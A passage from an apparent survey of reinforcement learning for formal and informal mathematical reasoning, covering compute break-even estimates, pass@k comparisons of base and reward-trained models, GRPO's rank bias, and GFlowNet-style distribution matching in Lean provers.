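| Goedel-Prover, supervised | Eight rounds of expert iteration | Online reinforcement learning | 3.0 on miniF2F, 32 samples |
| DeepSeek model tuned on STP | Expert iteration, then STP's proofs | Online reinforcement learning | 0.4 on miniF2F, 32 samples |

The gains aren't strictly comparable, because a point is harder to gain on some tests than on others and the later stages differ greatly in length. Still, the bottom three rows don't show how much a prover improves when it is first trained with a checker. The experiments that measured this were run in 2020 and 2022 on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

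### When reward training pays for itself

Even when a trained and an untrained prover can solve the same problems, one of them may do it more cheaply. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $N$ the number of problems that people will use the prover on, and $S$ the search needed per problem to reach a given solve rate. Training pays for itself if

$$C < N\,(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}).$$

Polu and colleagues' first-round model solved 41.2% of miniF2F's validation problems with 64 searches per problem, and their final model solved the same share with eight. A search took about 0.1 A100-hours, so training saved up to 5.6 A100-hours per problem. Training took about 2,000 A100-days, or 48,000 A100-hours. The prover would therefore have to attempt about 8,600 problems to save as much compute as training used, and miniF2F has only 488.

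The next table gives this and three similar estimates. For GPT-f, the effort counted includes only the search for new training proofs. For DeepSeek, it includes only the proofs sampled in one pass over the training theorems, with two kinds of prompt for each theorem. All the savings are upper limits, since a prover can stop as soon as it finds a proof.

| Prover | Training cost | Search saved per problem | Problems needed to break even |
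|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, two rounds | 40,000 GPU-hours | About 0.5 GPU-hours | About 80,000 |
| Polu and colleagues | 48,000 GPU-hours | 5.6 GPU-hours | About 8,600 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, at a score near 50% | 288,000 samples per pass | 64 samples | 4,500 per pass |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, at a score near 58% | 288,000 samples per pass | 76,800 samples | About 4 per pass |

The two DeepSeek rows describe the same training. At a score near 50%, reinforcement learning only cuts the number of samples from 128 to 64. Near 58%, it cuts the number from 102,400 to 25,600, so the compute saved on a handful of problems can make up for a whole pass of training. Reward training is therefore worthwhile for someone with many hard theorems to prove, but not for someone with a few easy ones.

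AlphaProof used far more compute, about 180,000 TPU-days, with more than half spent on the practice statements. Hubert and colleagues don't report how much search the supervised model would need to match the final one, so the table below shows the break-even point for two guesses at that amount.

| Search per problem with the trained model | Supervised model needs 100 times as much | Supervised model needs 1,000 times as much |
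|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | About 1.3 million problems | About 130,000 problems |
| 12 TPU-hours | About 3,600 problems | About 360 problems |

Training would have to save almost 700 TPU-days per problem to make up for the compute it used, if AlphaProof were applied only to the 258 problems of formal-imo. AlphaProof therefore almost certainly used more compute per problem as a test of olympiad mathematics than it would as a tool that mathematicians use every day. A developer who already had the practice statements would need less than half the training compute, and every number in the table would fall in proportion.

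The problem at hand has to justify the compute used for test-time reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in search kept adding about 4.1 points to AlphaProof's formal-imo score, search alone would need about 150 TPU-days per problem to match 50 TPU-days of test-time training. On the Putnam problems, by the same calculation, search would need only about 11 TPU-days to match 50 TPU-days of training. Both estimates probably understate the compute search would need, but they suggest that training on a single problem can be worthwhile for olympiad problems and wasteful for problems that a longer search would solve anyway.

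The rule fails if the earlier model would never find a proof however long it searched, because the saving then has no limit. The hardest inequalities that Polu and colleagues generated may be such a case, since repeated sampling solved none of them, but the model might have solved some after a million more attempts.

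## Whether reinforcement learning finds new proofs or makes known ones likelier

If a base model, given enough samples, can prove every theorem that its reward-trained version can, then reward training only saves computation, and a developer who avoids it loses only time and money. If the trained version proves theorems that the base model never would, extra sampling can't make up the difference. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing the two models' pass@k at large k.

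### Why the curves can cross

Take a benchmark of two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.01 per attempt. After reward training, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. The average scores are

$$\text{base: } 1-0.99^k, \qquad \text{trained: } \frac{1-0.1^k}{2}.$$

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
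| 10 | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| 68 | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 69 | 50.02% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The curves cross near k = 69 attempts. The training helps greatly if someone can make only one attempt, but someone with an exact checker and 256 attempts would do better with the base model.

Crossing curves don't prove that training taught the model nothing new. If the example included a third problem that the base model never solves and the trained model solves half the time, both scores would level off at two thirds, even though training had added one solvable problem and removed another.

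### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They worked mostly with informal mathematics, where a program checks only the model's final answer against the correct one. Researchers call training on such automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The main experiments used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a version of each that another group had already trained with GRPO. Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

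With one attempt, the trained models were clearly ahead. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results were similar in programming, where the starting model solved 23 problems in one block of about 50 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

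Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table shows how its scores changed on 821 held-out problems of the same kind and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
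| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model had lost 5.2 points at k = 256 on the held-out problems, or about 43 problems. At step 150 the loss was under one point, and on MATH500 the trained model was slightly ahead. Five other reward-training algorithms gave similar results. Most scored between 67.0% and 69.2% on the held-out problems, and the best scored 69.7%. These results are better evidence that reward training did little to widen the range of problems the model could solve than that base models always score higher at large k.

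Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's, the trained model did slightly better but still worse than the base model.

They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already among those the base models would write. Their evidence is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. But an average over tokens can hide a crucial step that the base model is very unlikely to write. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would still need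 about a million tries to produce it.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted individual questions and found that more lost a verified solution after reward training than gained one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internals and concludes that training changes the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

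### Longer training, more exploration and less overtraining

The length of training alone can't explain whether reward training widens the range of problems a model can solve. A project called ProRL prolonged reward training to test whether earlier runs had been too short. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike the training data, but levelled off on others. The model that Yue and colleagues trained, however, lost coverage the longer they trained it. The survey attributes the results to the base model, the task and the length of training together.

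Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame the usual KL penalty for keeping the model close to its starting point. Under that penalty, the best possible model only reweights the original model's outputs, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They reversed the penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs instead of the trained model's. The new penalty discourages the model from dropping outputs it could already write, but lets it try ones the original model would never produce. They also relaxed the penalty where rewards were low. These are their scores with 1,024 attempts per problem.

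| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| The same, after GRPO with the usual penalty | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| The same, after training with the new penalty | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, base | 64.6% | 60.0% |
| The same, after GRPO with the usual penalty | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| The same, after training with the new penalty | 63.0% | 65.3% |

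Each competition has 30 problems, so the larger model's lead over its base is one problem in 2024 and two in 2025. Yue and colleagues trained their model without the usual penalty and it still lost coverage, so the penalty can't be the only cause of the loss.

A third explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, and even a 2% success rate gives 99.4%. More training on such a problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model's most common solutions even more common, which can make it worse at other problems. Between the fifth pass and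 the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. The average therefore hid real gains, as in the three-problem example. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training had no successes to reinforce, so it worked by making failed attempts less likely.

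The full method weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@k from training on it further. The table compares it with plain policy gradient at k = 256.

| Benchmark | Base model | Plain policy gradient | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

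Weighted training kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and avoided the loss at large k. This is good evidence that reward training need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it can expand that range, because only the AIME score rose noticeably, by three problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a related method that protects problems the base model rarely solves, and concludes that this preserves coverage without extending it.

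*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) challenges the contrast between sharpening and discovery. Making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve problems with long solutions that were previously out of reach. In the earlier 20-step example, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.8 raises pass@256 from about 0.02% to about 95%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but someone who wants the theorem proved will now usually get a proof that the model would almost never have found before.

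### Why GRPO passes over rare proofs

GRPO makes a group of attempts at each theorem and compares their rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If Lean accepts two of 32 proofs, each accepted proof has an advantage of about 3.87 and each rejected one about −0.26. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. A successful attempt stops contributing to the update once it is, say, 20% more likely than when the model wrote it.

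If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from GRPO on the problems that could extend what it can solve. They gave the model a stronger teacher's solutions to a few problems near the limit of its ability before applying GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of that gain comes from imitating the teacher, so the result doesn't show what reward training can do alone.

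GRPO can also fail to learn from rare successes. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested this in Lean, starting from DeepSeek's supervised model. They trained it in one pass over 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and evaluated it on 200 held-out theorems. GRPO clearly improved the score when the model had up to 16 attempts per theorem. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and at the highest numbers tested, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting one.

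To improve pass@512, training must raise success rates that start near one in 512. Raising a success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds ten points to pass@1 but has no visible effect on pass@512. The same 20% relative increase from a starting rate of 1/512 adds almost nothing to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63.2% to 69.9%.

He and colleagues checked whether GRPO provided those increases. For the first 800 training theorems, they ranked the attempts at each theorem by their probability under the starting model, then checked whether training had made each correct proof more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were most probable to begin with, and almost never raised that of the least probable, a pattern they call *rank bias*.

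The bias is puzzling because the formula gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage. He and colleagues suspect that it comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the model's weights, and they reproduced the effect in a small artificial task. How often the model writes each proof may also contribute. In the earlier example of valid proofs A and B, a model that writes A four times as often as B also reinforces A four times as often.

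Their correction, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays less for a correct proof that the model already finds likely:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}_i}{G}\right).$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. With $G = 32$ and the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.25$, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable. If those are the only two correct proofs, their advantages are about 3.3 and 4.4, compared with 3.87 each without the rank adjustment. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the most probable proof can have a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

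Taking several training steps on each batch also helps. The first steps push common proofs up to the 20% limit, and later steps work on the rare ones. But a batch takes roughly 190 seconds with one step, and each extra step adds about 70 seconds.

The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved within 32 attempts. Each theorem appeared only once, so a model could improve only by using what it had learned from other theorems.

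| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Starting model, never updated | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with three steps per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The corrected method more than doubled GRPO's gain over the starting model. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, it raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%, which is about 11 more theorems proved. On miniF2F, which is less like the training set, pass@128 rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which on its own prevented the drop in pass@k at large k but produced little gain.

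A later method, from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), also shifts credit towards rare kinds of correct solution. With 256 attempts at each of 90 informal AIME problems, it solved eight that ordinary GRPO missed and missed four that GRPO solved. It produced only 12 correct answers in total on those eight problems, so another round of sampling could easily change the count.

### Mixed results from other Lean provers

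Rank bias doesn't always erase a prover's lead. DeepSeek's GRPO run started from the same supervised model and kept its lead up to 102,400 samples per problem, whereas Goedel-Prover's lead from GRPO had almost disappeared by 3,200. He and colleagues used different theorems from DeepSeek's and a lower learning rate, and either could explain why their results differ. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) mixed real Lean verdicts with a model's predictions of them. Training steps took about 31% less time, and the prover kept more of its original pass@32 than after GRPO with Lean's verdicts alone.

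In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) measured how narrow DeepSeek's reward-trained prover had become. It proved 42 of miniF2F's 244 test problems with 32 samples and no more with 64. Across those 64 samples, the prover tried only two different opening tactics on the median theorem, and only one on nearly half the theorems. When Burton made it work through a fixed list of openings and hints, it proved 60. Search can therefore recover some of a prover's lost variety without retraining.

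Burton attributes the narrowness to reward training, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because it compares the reward-trained prover with the base model and leaves out the supervised version between them. The base model proved nothing in Burton's tests, whereas Xin and colleagues measured 29.7% with 128 samples and a few example proofs in the prompt. The reward-trained prover scored 17% in Burton's tests and 50% in theirs with the same number of samples, so Burton's setup probably lowered both models' scores. Goedel-Prover, which Burton uses as a supervised control, also plateaued, solving 90 problems at both 16 and 32 samples.

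### Why a lucky guess can't pass in Lean

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the grader checked only the answers, a program that picked numbers at random would therefore be credited with about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts per problem (k = 1,024). The larger base model that Deng and colleagues tested scored 64.6% on AIME 2025 with that many attempts. That score alone can't rule out guessing, though it doesn't show that the model guessed.

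To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had written at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore inflated both models' scores but probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

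Guesses also distort training. When only one of 16 attempts is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct attempt when half are correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives this larger advantage whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it. A method designed to reinforce rare successes could make the distortion worse.

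In Lean, the answer is part of the theorem, and the model must supply the proof. The model may choose a tactic by luck, but if the kernel accepts the result, the theorem has a proof. A success at k = 1,024 is therefore as valid as one at k = 1, and rare successes are safe to reinforce. This makes Lean a cleaner setting for measuring which theorems a model can prove given enough attempts. However, He and colleagues started from a prover that had already been trained using Lean's proof checks, so their results don't show how far a purely predictive model could get.

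### What a finite number of samples can't settle

Suppose a base model fails to prove a theorem in 1,024 attempts, and its trained version proves it once in 20. From the base model's failures we can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. Pass@1,024 would be almost the same whether that chance was one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. In the first case the base model would need about 10,000 attempts, so training has saved computation, but in the second no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

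Testing a trained model on problems that its base model failed can also make luck look like new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has about a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Given another 1,024 attempts, the same model has a 64% chance of solving it. A fair comparison therefore needs a second batch of attempts from the base model. This matters for *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that defeated open models of up to 8 billion parameters at 1,024 attempts, and for the AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter model of Deng and colleagues had failed. Ordinary GRPO solved 25% of those from 2024 and 17% of those from 2025, while their own method solved 35% and 48%. The base model might have solved some of these in another batch.

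Theory doesn't settle the question either. The survey on scaling reasoning models notes that standard online training can't reach outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero, but a language model rarely gives any string a probability of exactly zero, so this limit rules out very little.

In Lean, evaluators could take a proof that the trained model found and, without more sampling, compute the probability that the base model would write exactly that text. The base model's total chance of proving the theorem must be at least that high. If the probability is one in 100,000, the base model could find a proof in at most about 100,000 attempts on average, and training has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. A probability of $10^{-40}$ would be inconclusive, because the base model might be far more likely to write a different valid proof.

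## Sampling valid proofs in proportion instead of maximizing reward

If a base model can write several valid proofs of a theorem, reward training may leave it writing only one. One proof is enough for that theorem, but proving a harder one may require a technique the model no longer uses. The alternative is to sample every valid proof in proportion to its posterior probability, so that a model that wrote valid proof A four times as often as valid proof B would continue to do so.

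A prover can already draw such samples by discarding whatever Lean rejects, but this is slow when valid proofs are rare. GFlowNets are meant to avoid this delay by training a model to draw the samples directly.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Give every complete proof attempt $y$ a reward $R(y)$ that is zero or more, and let $Z$ be the sum of all the rewards. A GFlowNet aims for

$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}.$$

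The "flow" in the name is the reward that passes through each unfinished object, which for text is a prefix. Let $F(s)$ be the total reward of all complete attempts that begin with the prefix $s$. The empty prefix has flow $Z$, and a finished attempt $y$ has flow $R(y)$. If the model chooses each next token in proportion to the flow of the prefix it produces, a step from $s$ to $s'$ has probability $F(s')/F(s)$. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole attempt cancels the intermediate flows and leaves $R(y)/Z$, as required.

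A chemist can assemble the same molecule in several orders, so a GFlowNet for molecules also has to model the steps backwards. Text written from left to right doesn't need this, because each prefix has only one predecessor. The condition therefore involves only the model's probability, the reward and $Z$. Taking logarithms and squaring the mismatch gives the *trajectory-balance loss*:

$$L(y) = \bigl(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\bigr)^2.$$

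Nobody knows $Z$ in advance, so training adjusts an estimate of it along with the model.

Training targets the posterior over proofs if $R(y)$ is the original model's probability for each valid proof and zero for each invalid one. $Z$ is then the original model's chance of proving the theorem in one attempt, so a good estimate of $Z$ would also indicate how hard the theorem is. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so in practice developers give failed attempts a tiny positive reward.

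Suppose the original model can write three valid proofs of `flip_and`. The printed proof has probability 0.05, a version using `h.2` and `h.1` instead of `h.right` and `h.left` has probability 0.03, and `exact h.symm` has probability 0.02, so $Z$ is 0.10. The first two proofs open with `apply And.intro`, which gives that opening a flow of 0.08, so the model should choose it 80% of the time. Now suppose reward training has moved nearly all the probability to the printed proof.

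| Proof | Reward $R$ | Target probability | Current probability | Mismatch before squaring | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed proof | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | 0.35 |
| With `h.2` and `h.1` | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −1.32 | 1.75 |
| `exact h.symm` | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 | 5.30 |

Training lowers a proof's probability when its mismatch is positive and raises it when the mismatch is negative. The most underrepresented proof gets the strongest push each time it is sampled. Plain reward training would not correct these mismatches, since every attempt here is valid and earns the full reward.

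However, the model writes `exact h.symm` only once in 50 attempts, so the strong push comes rarely. To remedy this, the training attempts can come from human proofs, stored attempts or a more random version of the model. They don't have to come from the current model, because a model that matches the target has zero loss on every attempt, whatever its source.

### Paying for the search once

Hu, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, applied GFlowNets to language models. They start from tasks in which a model can easily score a text but has trouble writing it. For example, given "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", a model has to supply the sentence between them. It can compute how likely the story is with "She ate a mouse" in the middle, but it writes from left to right and can't take the ending into account.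 Finding a chain of reasoning between a question and a known answer poses the same problem.

One could sample many middle sentences and keep those that fit, repeating the search for each new story. *Amortized inference* moves that computation into training. The model trains on many stories until it can write a fitting sentence directly, which spreads the training computation over all its later uses.

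In the simplest experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model had to generate random whole numbers between 0 and 100. It produced some numbers much more often than others. After training with PPO, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, the model gave valid numbers but its output was still heavily biased, because every valid number earned the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the output's KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. In more practical tests, GFlowNet training beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with ten labelled examples. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it beat both supervised fine-tuning and PPO by 63%.

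In theorem proving, amortization, like expert iteration, only saves time unless it also helps the model prove theorems it wasn't trained on. Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Proof Flow: a GFlowNet prover in Lean

In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a Lean prover this way, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. They started with ReProver, an existing tactic generator with about 350 million parameters. Different tactic sequences can lead to the same proof state in Lean, which would bring back the problem of states with several predecessors. They avoided this problem by giving the model all the earlier tactics as well as the current state.

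The theorems came from LeanDojo, a dataset extracted from Mathlib. Ho and colleagues kept only theorems with human proofs of at most three tactics, which were short enough to fit in memory. They used 1,000 theorems for training and 20 for testing. Training took 2,000 steps on one A100 chip. Each batch held the human proof and five attempts by the model.

A complete proof earned a reward of 1. An attempt that ended in a Lean error earned at most $e^{-15}$, about 0.0000003, and less if its tactics were long. For unfinished attempts without errors, the reward depended on the probability the untuned ReProver assigned to their tactics. One variation dropped this partial credit. The variations also differed in whether training reused stored attempts, which the full method did about half the time.

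At test time the prover ran a best-first search, which always expands the most promising state found so far. It had 30 seconds per theorem and tried eight tactics per state, compared with ten minutes and 64 tactics in ReProver's own evaluation.

| Model | Theorems proved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| ReProver, no further training | 4 |
| Supervised training on the human proofs | 9 |
| GFlowNet, full method | 9 |
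| GFlowNet, no stored attempts | 8 |
| GFlowNet, no stored attempts or partial credit | 9 |

GFlowNet training doubled the original score, but so did supervised training on the same human proofs, which is simpler and was more stable. Ho and colleagues judge that supervised training did better at this scale. With only 20 theorems, a score of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 68%. They also tested each model every 20 steps and reported its best result on those same 20 theorems, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. Two of the GFlowNet runs peaked about two thirds of the way through training and then declined.

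The experiment also doesn't answer the main question, because it has no reward-maximizing baseline (the PPO comparison was still in preparation) and counts theorems proved without measuring whether the model kept more kinds of proof. Every batch included human proofs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the GFlowNet loss from the effect of imitation.

Another weakness of the reward, which matters for anyone who tries this on a larger scale, is that it leaves out the original model's probabilities, so the target isn't the posterior over proofs. Every complete proof has the same target probability. Failed attempts of the same length also have equal probabilities, which are much lower, but there are far more of them. The 12 million strings of five lower-case letters are nearly all gibberish in Lean, and by the published formula their rewards add up to about 2.3, more than twice that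 of a complete proof. Six-letter strings add more than 50. A model that matched this target exactly would write almost nothing but gibberish. Training never came close to that, and it started from a model that already wrote plausible tactics. Multiplying each reward by the original model's probability fixes the problem, because all the failures together then have a reward of at most $e^{-15}$.

### A larger test of matching in Lean

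No one seems to have since trained a larger prover with a GFlowNet loss. The closest is the 7-billion-parameter model of Kruszewski and colleagues, who aimed for the exact posterior over proofs using a different method. They started from DeepSeek's supervised prover, trained it on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others.

Their method scores each attempt by comparing the target probability $p(y)$ with the model's current probability:

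$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1.$$

The setting $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly training favours valid proofs that the model writes too rarely. Suppose the target for proofs A and B is 0.8 and 0.2, and the model writes A with probability 0.76, B with probability 0.04 and an invalid proof otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the scores are about +0.04 for A, +2.34 for B and −1 for the invalid proof, so training strongly favours B. With $\alpha = 0.999$, A and B both score almost exactly 0 and the invalid proof still scores −1. Only validity then affects the score, and the method becomes ordinary policy gradient. A developer can therefore move from matching the target to maximizing reward by raising $\alpha$, while keeping the model, theorems and amount of training fixed.

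| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised prover) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Matching, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Matching, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Nearly pure maximizing, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% |

Matching with $\alpha = 0.25$ proved 15 more theorems than plain GRPO within 256 attempts, but its success rate on a single attempt was eight percentage points lower. Matching also kept more of the starting model's variety of tactics. The Shannon index, which rises when a prover spreads its choices over more options, was 2.81 for the starting model's tactics, 2.65 after matching and 1.64 after GRPO. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in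 all 16 attempts.

The gain over the starting model is much smaller, at four theorems out of 200, and comes from the best of more than a dozen settings tested on the same theorems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching avoids the losses that maximizing causes, but only weak evidence that matching extends what a prover can do.

None of these models came near the target either. A model that had learned the posterior for every theorem would have a pass@1 of 100%, but the matching model reached 62.0% on the test theorems. It may have kept part of its variety just because training changed it less.

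### FlowRL on informal mathematics

The largest test of the GFlowNet loss itself comes from informal mathematics. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and compared them with models trained by three reward-maximizing algorithms. FlowRL's reward includes the original model's probability, which avoids the gibberish problem. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

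| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

FlowRL has the best average at both sizes, but its lead varies a lot. On AMC 2023, a set of high-school competition problems, the smaller FlowRL model scored ten points below its GRPO counterpart. The large gap at 32 billion parameters may be partly due to a poor GRPO run, since the GRPO model scored 19.0% on the Minerva benchmark, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model.

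These scores measure average accuracy, which reward maximization is supposed to be good at. There is less evidence on variety. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. In programming, where Zhu and colleagues did report pass@16, FlowRL scored 56.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO. They report no results with hundreds of attempts, where matching should have its largest advantage.

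Two practical changes also complicate the comparison. The first corrects for the fact that some training answers come from a slightly older version of the model. Without this correction, the smaller model's average falls from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three competing methods. That drop of 8.9 points is larger than the three-point gap between FlowRL and GRPO.

The second divides the log-probability of each answer by its length $|y|$, because the plain loss became unstable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. This alters the target. Setting the new loss to zero gives

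$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{|y|\,(\beta r(y)-\log Z)},$$

where $r$ is the reward for the answer and $\beta$, here 15, sets how much it counts. Two correct answers of different lengths no longer keep their original ratio in general. Zhu and colleagues also rescale the reward within each group of attempts, so an answer's target depends on which other answers the model happened to write. FlowRL may well be a better training method than GRPO, but it doesn't sample from the posterior that the theory describes.

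### Power sampling: sharpening with no checker

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no reward and leave the model's weights unchanged. They reason that if reward training mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, one could sharpen it directly. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, and rescale. With the fourth power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

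This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately. In an example adapted from theirs, one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.44, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.28 each. With a power of two, sharpening token by token weights the openings by $0.44^2$ and $0.56^2$, so the sampler picks the second 62% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weights them by $0.44^2$ and $0.28^2+0.28^2$, so the sampler picks the first 55% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours openings that lead to one likely answer over those that lead to many unlikely ones.

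Computing the sharpened distribution exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random point in the text and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one, and sometimes keeps it otherwise. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally.

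| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

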